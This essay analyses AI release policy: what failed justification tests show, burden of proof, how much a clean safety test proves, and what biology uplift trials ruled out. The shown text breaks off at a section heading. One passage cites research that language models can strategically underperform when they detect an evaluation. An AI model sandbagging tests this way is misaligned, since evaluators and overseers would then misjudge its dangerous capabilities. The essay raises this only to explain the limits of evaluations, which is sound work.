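# Failed justification tests, remaining risk and the burden of proof in AI release policy

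## What does it mean when a release measure fails its test?

AI release policy covers decisions about who may use a new model, in what form and from what date. Developers make most of these decisions and governments make some. The most capable models can help defenders find flaws in software and help attackers exploit them, so developers and governments sometimes limit a release. A release measure is any such limit or condition, from an extra safeguard to withholding the model entirely.

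Added safeguards are the mildest kind of release measure. A developer might train the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, or add a filter that blocks them. Staged access opens a model to a few customers first and to others later. In June 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and expected to widen access within weeks, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A developer can also restrict a model to selected users for now, as Google did with its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

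A developer can limit access to a model by withholding its weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that withholds the weights can still sell access through its website or its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. A developer can also delay release. Late in 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

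Release measures at the least make customers wait and lose developers revenue, so people ask what would justify them. A justification test is a stated condition that the case for a measure has to meet before the measure counts as justified.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, published conditions for releasing model weights in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading frontier models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that falls below the strongest open-weight model, but one that matches or beats it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. According to Inc. Russia, a model enters the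 highest tier if it equals the leading closed systems in any one of the four areas. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model in that tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its own red lines. If it cannot show that margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular capabilities. It decides separately whether to offer access through its website and API.

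In that top tier, models are withheld by default, and publishing one requires evidence. A government or developer can instead make release the default and require a case for withholding a model. If that case falls short, the withholding measure is unsupported, but it is less obvious what else follows.

### Three claims and the logic between them

People who hear that a release measure has failed its test may conclude any of three things. The first is that the risk is absent, meaning the model would not cause the harm in question if released as planned. The second is that the measure is unsupported, meaning the available evidence does not meet the justification test. The third is that the measure is wrong, meaning that adopting it would leave people worse off than not adopting it.

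These claims depend on different facts. Whether the risk is absent depends on the model and the people who will use it. Whether the measure is unsupported depends on the evidence found by a given date, so the answer can change even if the model does not. Whether the measure is wrong depends on what would happen with and without it, which may become clear only years later, or never.

Whether a measure is supported, whether it is right and whether the risk is severe are separate questions. A developer that delays a model on a hunch, and finds a serious flaw during the delay, has taken an unsupported measure that turned out to be right. A measure can also be wrong when the risk is severe, because it does nothing about that risk. Adopting a measure also does not imply that anyone has found a danger. Scripps News reported that Anthropic put off the early training of its next model by six weeks,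 and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step that no safety or security risk had prompted.

A little notation makes the gaps easier to see. Let T stand for "the evidence meets the test", J for "the measure is justified" and R for "the release carries the risk". A policy often takes the form

T → J (if the evidence meets the test, the measure is justified).

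If T is false, nothing follows about J, because the rule covers only the case in which T is true. Concluding that J is also false is a mistake logicians call "denying the antecedent". Rain makes the street wet, but a burst water main can also make it wet when there is no rain. Similarly, a developer might promise to withhold a model's weights if a trial finds that the model helps novices grow a pathogen. If the trial finds no such help, withholding the weights could still be justified because the model is very good at breaking into hospital networks.

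To get from a failed test to an unjustified measure, the test has to be a necessary condition:

J → T (the measure is justified only if the evidence meets the test).

From this rule and the falsity of T, it does follow that J is false. Laws and company policies can be written so that the test is necessary, and then a failed test settles whether the measure may go ahead under that law or policy. But R appears in neither rule. A person who wants to conclude that the risk is absent needs a further premise:

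R → T (if the release carried the risk, the evidence would meet the test).

The inference from "unsupported" to "safe" depends entirely on this premise, which people seldom state when they draw the inference. The premise is an empirical claim about how good the search was and what the test measured, and it is often false.

DeepSeek's top tier has the same structure in reverse. The company publishes the weights only if it has documented a safety margin. Without that documentation the weights stay unpublished, but this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A documented margin might not be enough for release either, since "only if" leaves room for other reasons to withhold the weights.

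### Five ways to fail with the risk still there

The premise R → T is false whenever a release measure can fail its test even though the risk is real. This can happen in at least five ways.

A release measure may fail its test because nobody has looked for the evidence. If the test demands evidence of harm, even the most dangerous model would fail to trigger it on the day its training ended, because no one would have run an experiment yet. Evidence can also be missing because the developer tested the wrong version of the model. When DeepSeek may publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards of its online service, since outsiders who download the weights can run it that way. A company that tested only the version with safeguards would have a clean record for its online service but no test results for the weights it was about to publish. Evaluators also have to look at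 more than capability. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the newspaper Beijing News, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it is willing to do it, and whether the mitigations available on a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A developer that has answered only the first question could still have missed risks from the model's willingness to cause harm or from inadequate mitigations.

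A release measure may also fail its test because the study looking for harm was too weak to detect it reliably. A trial with a handful of participants can easily miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with little power will probably return a null result, meaning it found no harm, whether or not the model is dangerous. How much anyone should learn from that result depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. When the ratio is close to one, the null result provides almost no reassurance.

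The risk may also be real without coming from this release. If people can already do the same damage with a web search or a model they downloaded last year, withholding one more model changes little. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline. DeepSeek's lowest tier relies on this kind of comparison, because a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model supposedly gives attackers little that they lack. That is a sensible reason to release the weaker model, but it doesn't show that the strongest open-weight model is harmless, and withholding the weaker model would not remove any danger the stronger one already poses.

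A release measure sometimes fails its test because it would not reduce the risk. In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. By then, models had broken into other companies' systems during testing, before any customer had used them. Restricting customers does not prevent that kind of harm. A proposal to restrict them might therefore fail its test because the danger comes from elsewhere, even if that danger is larger than the proposal's supporters believed.

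Finally, the measure may work but do too much harm. A rule that kept every capable model off the market would prevent much misuse, but it would also deprive cyber defenders of the tools they use to find flaws before attackers do.

The right response depends on why the measure failed. If the evidence was missing or weak, new research can reverse the result, so the sensible next step is to do that research. If the measure is ineffective or too burdensome for its benefits, it could be right to reject it even when the exact size of the risk is known, so more research into the risk may not help and the next step is to look for a better measure. If the risk comes from models that are already public, the remedy has to act on those models or on their targets, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

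### A strong measure and a light one

A measure can fail on cost while the risk stays where it was, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a release carries a 5% chance of a harm worth 1,000 units, where a unit is any common yardstick for losses, such as a million dollars. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. To pass the justification test, a measure must prevent more expected harm than it costs. A strong measure, such as withholding the weights, would remove 10% of the risk, or 5 units, at a cost of 8 units, so it fails. A light measure, such as a period of staged access, would remove 6%, or 3 units, at a cost of 1 unit, so it passes.

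| Option | Expected harm removed | Cost | Net benefit | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Light measure | 3 | 1 | +2 | 47 |
| Strong measure | 5 | 8 | −3 | 45 |

The strong measure fails, but the expected harm is still the 50 units the calculation began with. Reporting that "the risk turned out not to justify action" makes two mistakes, because the risk remains and the light measure passes. A review that rejects the strong measure without considering the light one misses 2 units of net benefit.

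The example also shows that a strong measure should be compared with a lighter one when the lighter one is available. Suppose that the strong measure does everything the light one does and more. Its extra strictness then prevents 2 further units of harm (5 − 3) but adds 7 further units of cost (8 − 1), so it isn't worthwhile.

This comparison can overturn a seemingly favourable result. Suppose the chance of the harm is p instead of 5%. The strong measure then removes 100p units and the light one 60p. The strong measure passes the simple test against doing nothing if 100p exceeds 8, which requires p to be above 8%. It passes against the light measure only if the additional 40p exceeds the additional 7, which requires p to be above 17.5%. At a 10% chance, for example, the strong measure is better than doing nothing, with a net benefit of 2 units, but it is still the wrong choice because the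 light measure has a net benefit of 5.

The light measure passes its test if p, the chance of harm, is above about 1.7%. So experts could argue for a long time over whether p is 3% or 7% without changing the decision about either measure. In real cases, the probability is usually a guess and people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of a very large loss, but the order of the comparison stays the same however they settle that.

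### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance (*argumentum ad ignorantiam*) draws a conclusion from the absence of proof. In release policy, it can be used to conclude that a model is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, or that it is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe. Both premises are true of a newly finished model that hasn't been tested, but the two conclusions contradict each other.

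The term "argument from ignorance" goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, who used it in 1690 in a slightly different sense. He was describing a debater who requires his opponent to accept the proof on offer "or to assign a better". Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, points out that Locke meant an unfair way to put pressure on an opponent, and that his definition does not mention missing evidence. Locke objected to the tactic in a passage reproduced in ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance*, saying that my not knowing a better way does not prove that another man's way is right. A developer uses the same tactic when it publishes its own safety evaluation and challenges critics to produce a better one. If the critics have no access to the model, their silence does not strengthen the evaluation.

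The modern version is sometimes sound. In *Burden of Proof* (1988), the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton gives the example of a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man named Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators may reasonably conclude, for the time being, that he is not one, because such a thorough search would probably have found something if he were. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* states the general condition: the argument is cogent when, if the claim were true, people would know it to be true. This condition closely resembles the missing premise R → T. A clean test record supports "this model is safe" to the extent that the tests would have caught a dangerous one.

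In Walton's second, harder example, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded and treats it as loaded. Walton counts this as another reasonable argument from ignorance. Hinton disagrees, and his argument is better. Larry infers only that the gun might be loaded, and he acts cautiously because treating a loaded gun as unloaded could do serious harm. His lack of evidence justifies that caution without supporting any conclusion about whether the gun is loaded.

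Applied to AI, Hinton's correction means that we can't conclude that a model is dangerous just because no one has shown it to be safe. Someone may still sensibly hold back a model without believing it is dangerous. Whether the benefits of that caution outweigh its drawbacks in a given case is a separate question, and the arithmetic used for strong and light measures applies here too.

### Who loses when the evidence runs out

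Walton also allows arguments from ignorance where a rule fixes in advance which side has to prove its case. This rule, the burden of proof, determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. For example, if a prosecutor fails to prove guilt, the court is right to return a verdict of not guilty even though nobody has proved innocence.

Walton's everyday example is a lost dress. A customer seeks compensation for a dress she says she left at the dry cleaner's, but she has lost her receipt. The cleaner produces his books, which contain no record of the dress, and the judge rules for him because the customer had the burden of proof and did not meet it. She may still be telling the truth, since the judge decided who bears the loss without finding out where the dress went. Walton adds that the customer could not instead have argued that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner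 had failed to prove she didn't.

The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence. It may fall on a different party from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the court orders the cleaner to hand over his books because nobody else has them. He then has the burden of production, but the customer still has the burden of proof, so she loses if the books are illegible.

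The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a party to meet the burden of proof. Walton lists three legal standards, in ascending order: preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a friend remembers driving the customer to the shop with a dress over her arm, that testimony might be enough for a preponderance, but it would hardly prove the matter beyond reasonable doubt.

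People who argue over a release measure can disagree about any of these settings while agreeing on every fact about the model. A government might have to prove its case for a restriction, while the developer, who holds the test results, has to supply them. One consideration in choosing among such rules, according to Walton, is safety, which can be a reason to set the burden higher against one side. He mentions the doctor in an emergency who presumes that the patient's life is in danger when the situation is unclear and the drawbacks of acting are acceptable. But according to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton came to think that arguments from ignorance often go wrong when someone reverses the burden of proof and the other party then has great difficulty meeting it, especially where real evidence is hard to find. Demanding that a developer prove a model harmless in every possible use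 would be an example.

DeepSeek's tiers place the burden of proof differently for different models. A model in the lowest tier can be released once it passes the prescribed checks, without a documented safety margin. In the top tier, those who want to publish the weights must document a margin, and they can't publish if their evidence is inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence about the margin therefore blocks a top-tier release but not a lowest-tier one, and it doesn't establish how dangerous either model is.

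## When is a clean safety test evidence that a model is safe?

In a typical safety test, evaluators send a model prompts that ask for something harmful, and a person or another program judges each answer. If none of the answers is harmful, the developer has a clean result. Critics who think the developer is overstating what this result shows often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

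That saying is only half true. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk has good evidence that there is none, because they would almost certainly have noticed a carton. The same look is almost no evidence that the food is free of salmonella, because they couldn't have seen the bacteria even if they were there.

Safety tests differ in the same way, so the premise R → T (if the release carried the risk, the evidence would meet the test) can be nearly true or far from true. In simple cases we can calculate how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

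### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Suppose evaluators send a model n prompts. Let p₁ be the probability that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to any one prompt, and p₀ the probability that an acceptable model does. Assume the prompts are independent trials, so that a harmless answer to one doesn't make a harmless answer to the next any more likely.

A dangerous model answers one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − p₁, and all n prompts with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ. For an acceptable model, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, written Λ:

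Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The odds that the model is dangerous are the probability that it is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable. The test result multiplies these odds by Λ.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public test set AdvBench. Suppose a dangerous model would answer 1% of the prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.5%. The dangerous model then has about a 0.5% chance of a clean result and the acceptable model about a 7.4% chance, so their ratio, Λ, is about 0.07. A clean result is therefore strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test should lower that to about 7%.

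Now suppose the rates are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.05%. The dangerous model gets a clean result 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, so Λ is 0.77. The same person's estimate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

When the rates are small, Λ is close to e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)), where n(p₁ − p₀) is the number of additional harmful answers evaluators should expect from a dangerous model. They should expect 2.6 more in the first case, so seeing none is surprising, but only 0.26 more in the second, where seeing none is unremarkable.

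A low rate of harmful answers doesn't imply a low risk. If a model gives usable instructions for an attack once in a thousand requests, an attacker can ask a thousand times. For the worst harms, the rates that would worry people may be so low that a test could easily miss them, which would make a clean result weak evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires guessing both p₁ and p₀. Evaluators who saw no harm can instead estimate an upper limit on the harm rate. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained how in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). According to their rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

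*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) explains where the 3 comes from. If the probability of the event is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 520 prompts the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. A clean result is therefore compatible with about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests like those in the test.

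Eypasch and colleagues, writing for surgeons, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest.

The rule of three ignores what people knew before the test, so it can be too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times that of the old one.

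But the doctors probably had good reason to expect the new agent to resemble the old one. Suppose their average estimate of the new agent's risk was 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and they were 95% sure it was below 0.75%. Winkler and colleagues calculate that after 167 patients without a reaction, the average estimate should fall to 0.022%, and they can be 95% sure the risk is below 0.11%. Most of the difference between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from what the doctors believed beforehand.

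AI developers could similarly draw on the record of their earlier models. This is reasonable if the new model is only slightly more capable, but much less so if people are worried about the new model because it can do things no earlier model could.

### How many prompts are enough?

Kaur also uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how many prompts a developer needs for a clean result to provide a chosen strength of evidence. The table shows how many clean answers it takes to divide the odds that the model is dangerous by 2, 10 and 100, assuming an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one.

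| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to divide the odds by 10 | Prompts to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Whether a developer should aim for 2, 10 or 100 depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one. Whatever the target, a harm rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many prompts.

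This leads to Kaur's main claim, that below some harm rate no feasible set of prompts can certify that a model is safe. If evaluators can run at most N independent prompts, and r is the acceptable rate divided by the dangerous rate, a clean result can reach a likelihood ratio of τ only if the dangerous rate is above roughly

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test. If r is one half, a clean test of that size halves the odds (τ = 0.5) only if the dangerous rate is above 0.0014%, or about one harmful answer in 72,000. It divides the odds by ten only if the rate is above one in 22,000. Below those rates, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

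The paper is a preprint by a single author at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security firm, so its conclusions need checking. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and recalculating the likelihood ratios and prompt counts gives the same figures. The limit of 100,000 prompts is easier to question, because a developer that could run a million independent prompts would lower the boundary tenfold. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

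Kaur then compares eight public test suites with these requirements. The comparison uses the number of prompts in each suite and a range of assumed harm rates, and Kaur ran no new tests on any model. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep its chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At a rate of 0.1%, the same limit requires 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100. A dangerous model with this harm rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

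Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. Evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench would have only a 23% chance of detecting that drop, and none of the eight suites reaches 80%.

These figures reflect only the suites' size. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a clean result on either would be poor evidence about harmful answers however many prompts the suite had. Kaur's estimate that current suites fall short "by three orders of magnitude" for rare harms also depends on how rare the harm is. AdvBench is about 890 times too small to divide the odds by ten at a harm rate of 0.001%, but only about 90 times too small at 0.01%.

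Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, and calculates that it is 1.4 times as strong with 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%. This is correct but misleading, because at that rate both results are evidence of safety. A dangerous model would give about five harmful answers on average, so seeing only one is also a reason to think that the model is acceptable. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one failure that evaluators can reproduce nearly proves that it can, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't.

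### What else has to be true of the test

The calculations so far assume that the test prompts resemble the requests the model will receive after release. If they don't, a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate in actual use. A model might refuse all 520 requests in English and comply with the same requests in another language.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Most people who use chatbots aren't trying to cause harm, so some difference is to be expected. Real attacks would be a better comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

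The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Test suites tend to include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of 153 independent prompts. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio then rises from 0.07 to about 0.46, which turns strong evidence into weak evidence. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate.

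Developers don't always publish enough for readers to make such a correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't work out the rate of bad responses, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

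Evaluators also need to know how often their method catches a dangerous model. They can find out by running it on a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous capability. Similarly, a laboratory that checks drinking water for a bacterium also runs its test on a sample it has deliberately contaminated. If that sample comes back clean, the test doesn't work, and the laboratory can't conclude anything from it about the drinking water.

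Positive controls matter most when experts attack a model by adjusting each message to the model's last answer. Kaur counts a whole campaign of such messages as one trial, even if it includes a hundred, because the messages depend on one another. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If a dangerous model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts from a fixed list and an acceptable one to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide equally strong evidence. A skilful attack can therefore provide evidence that would be too expensive to get from a fixed list.

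However, if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and its failure is only weak evidence that a model is acceptable. Evaluators therefore also need the success rate against acceptable models, which is harder to measure. Kaur invented these percentages for illustration. According to the paper, almost no laboratory publishes the success rate of its method on a positive control.

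Even a good positive control can mislead if the model under test behaves differently from the reference model. Van der Weij and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaur, found that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations. If a dangerous model performs worse when it detects a test, it is more likely to get a clean result. This moves the likelihood ratio closer to one and makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety.

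### "Not significant" does not mean "equivalent"

Many safety studies compare two groups instead of counting harmful answers from one model. For example, trials of AI help with laboratory biology compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. If chance could easily explain the difference between the groups, researchers call it "not statistically significant". Readers often misread this as showing that there was no difference.

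*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if one treatment was better by the amount they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and wrongly took this to show that the treatments were equally effective. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

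Repeating small studies doesn't solve the problem if people just count how many were significant. Altman and Bland report that only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect. Combining the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors took years to appreciate that the treatment worked, partly because most of the trials looked like failures.

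Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two things are about the same. Before seeing the data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they will treat as unimportant. They then start from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin and need enough evidence to reject that assumption, whereas in an ordinary significance test they look for evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

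Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model's rate of harmful answers is within half a percentage point of its old model's. In each of the three invented studies below, the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts and the new one to 1.1%.

| Prompts per model | 90% interval for the increase (percentage points) | Statistically significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.5 points? |
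|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.65 to +0.85 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | −0.14 to +0.34 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | +0.03 to +0.17 | Yes | Yes |

The studies with 1,000 and 10,000 prompts both find "no significant difference", but only the one with 10,000 shows that the models are about equally safe. With 100,000 prompts, the difference is significant but still too small to matter by the developer's standard. If the developer only cares whether the new model is worse, it can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

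The value of an equivalence test depends on its margin. Even a margin of half a percentage point would allow up to 5,000 additional harmful answers over a million such requests. Researchers who don't fix a margin in advance can also disagree afterwards about what their confidence interval means. A later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004), criticised the conclusion drawn from one trial that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections. The confidence interval still allowed an absolute reduction in risk of 18%, and the researchers had been looking for a reduction of 25%. If they had stated in advance that any reduction under 20% was unimportant, readers could have argued about that choice directly.

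### Three verdicts

If evaluators report only that they "found no evidence of harm," readers cannot tell whether the test was good enough to detect it. Evaluators should therefore state which of three results they reached: they found the harm, they looked for it adequately and did not find it, or the test was uninformative.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, recommend a similar division for content moderation, the removal of prohibited posts from online platforms. They work at Meta and propose checking a platform's error rate by counting the removals that it reverses on appeal. Suppose a platform aims to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong but lets people appeal only 2% of them. Even if every appeal succeeded, only 2% of removals would be reversed, so the check could never show that the platform had missed its target. Agarwal and colleagues would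 call this result uninformative. They also want platforms to announce the boundary between "no finding" and "uninformative" before extracting any data, since a platform that sets it afterwards can present a useless check as a pass.

Their paper is purely theoretical, and a good model test can improve on their method in one respect. They don't treat "no finding" as evidence of good moderation, because people whose posts were wrongly removed may not have appealed. Evaluators can treat a clean result as evidence of safety if they have measured how often their test catches a dangerous model and how often it flags an acceptable one.

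To draw the line before testing a model, evaluators state the harm rate that would worry them, the likelihood ratio that a clean result has to reach, and how well the method must perform on a positive control. The same data can then lead to different verdicts for different dangers. Suppose evaluators require a likelihood ratio of 0.1 or lower, and a model answers 520 independent and representative prompts without harm. If they were worried about a harm rate of 1% and would accept 0.5%, they looked adequately and found nothing. The test was uninformative if they were worried about a rate of 0.1% and would accept 0.05%, because they would then need 4,602 clean answers to reach the required ratio.

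## What did trials of AI help with laboratory biology rule out?

Nobody can ethically run an experiment to see whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons. Researchers instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a related task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. In a typical uplift trial, some participants get a language model and the internet, and the rest get only the internet.

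Several of these trials found no statistically significant uplift. If a release measure can be justified only by proof of uplift, these results would not justify it. They are more reassuring if the trials could have detected even a small uplift.

### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at RAND, an American research institute, that used language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model.

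Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the scores for biological and operational feasibility by taking the square root of their product, so that a low score on either would lower the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A plan with a 9 and a 1 gets a 3 instead of a 5.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model, and concluded that the models could not help with planning a biological attack. This result is weak support for that conclusion, because only four teams worked without a model. The quality of the plans is better support. According to Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, no team produced a plan that the experts thought likely to succeed. The models' help was therefore not enough to produce such a plan in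 this trial, though a model could still have improved a plan that remained unlikely to succeed.

Walsh also points to an extra team that RAND added partway through. Its members knew language models well but had no background in biology or in military or security operations. With a model's help, they scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. One team is weak evidence, but Mouton and colleagues inferred that a team's make-up probably mattered more than its access to a model. Such large differences between teams also make a model's effect harder to detect in a small trial.

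OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and gave a random half of each group access to the model. Everyone completed five written tasks about stages in making a biological threat. The specialists who marked the answers did not know who had used GPT-4.

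Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may have come from the version rather than from their expertise. OpenAI called the uplift mild at most and reported that neither gain was statistically significant.

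That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who makes 50 comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect two or three "significant" results by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 comparisons, so a full correction would lower the threshold to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

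Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate and hid a real effect. He wrote that the correction suits researchers who search through many patterns with no prior hypothesis, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He added that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, which would happen by luck only 1 time in 32.

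That last figure overstates his case because the same people did all five tasks. If the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with the model reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. But if the model made no difference, the GPT-4 group would still get at least four of those five high scores by chance about 17% of the time.

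Marcus has a stronger case against the correction itself. OpenAI wanted its trial to serve as a tripwire, and it said that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes a trial more likely to miss real effects. However, removing the correction would change only whether the result was called statistically significant. The experts' gain would still be 0.88 points, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

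### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested what people could do in a laboratory, whereas RAND and OpenAI tested what people could write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

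The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and gave no technical instruction. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

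Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, at least four of the nine successes would fall in the AI group by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). This is not the probability that AI made no difference.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of people would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Far fewer succeeded, so by their calculation the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

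### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

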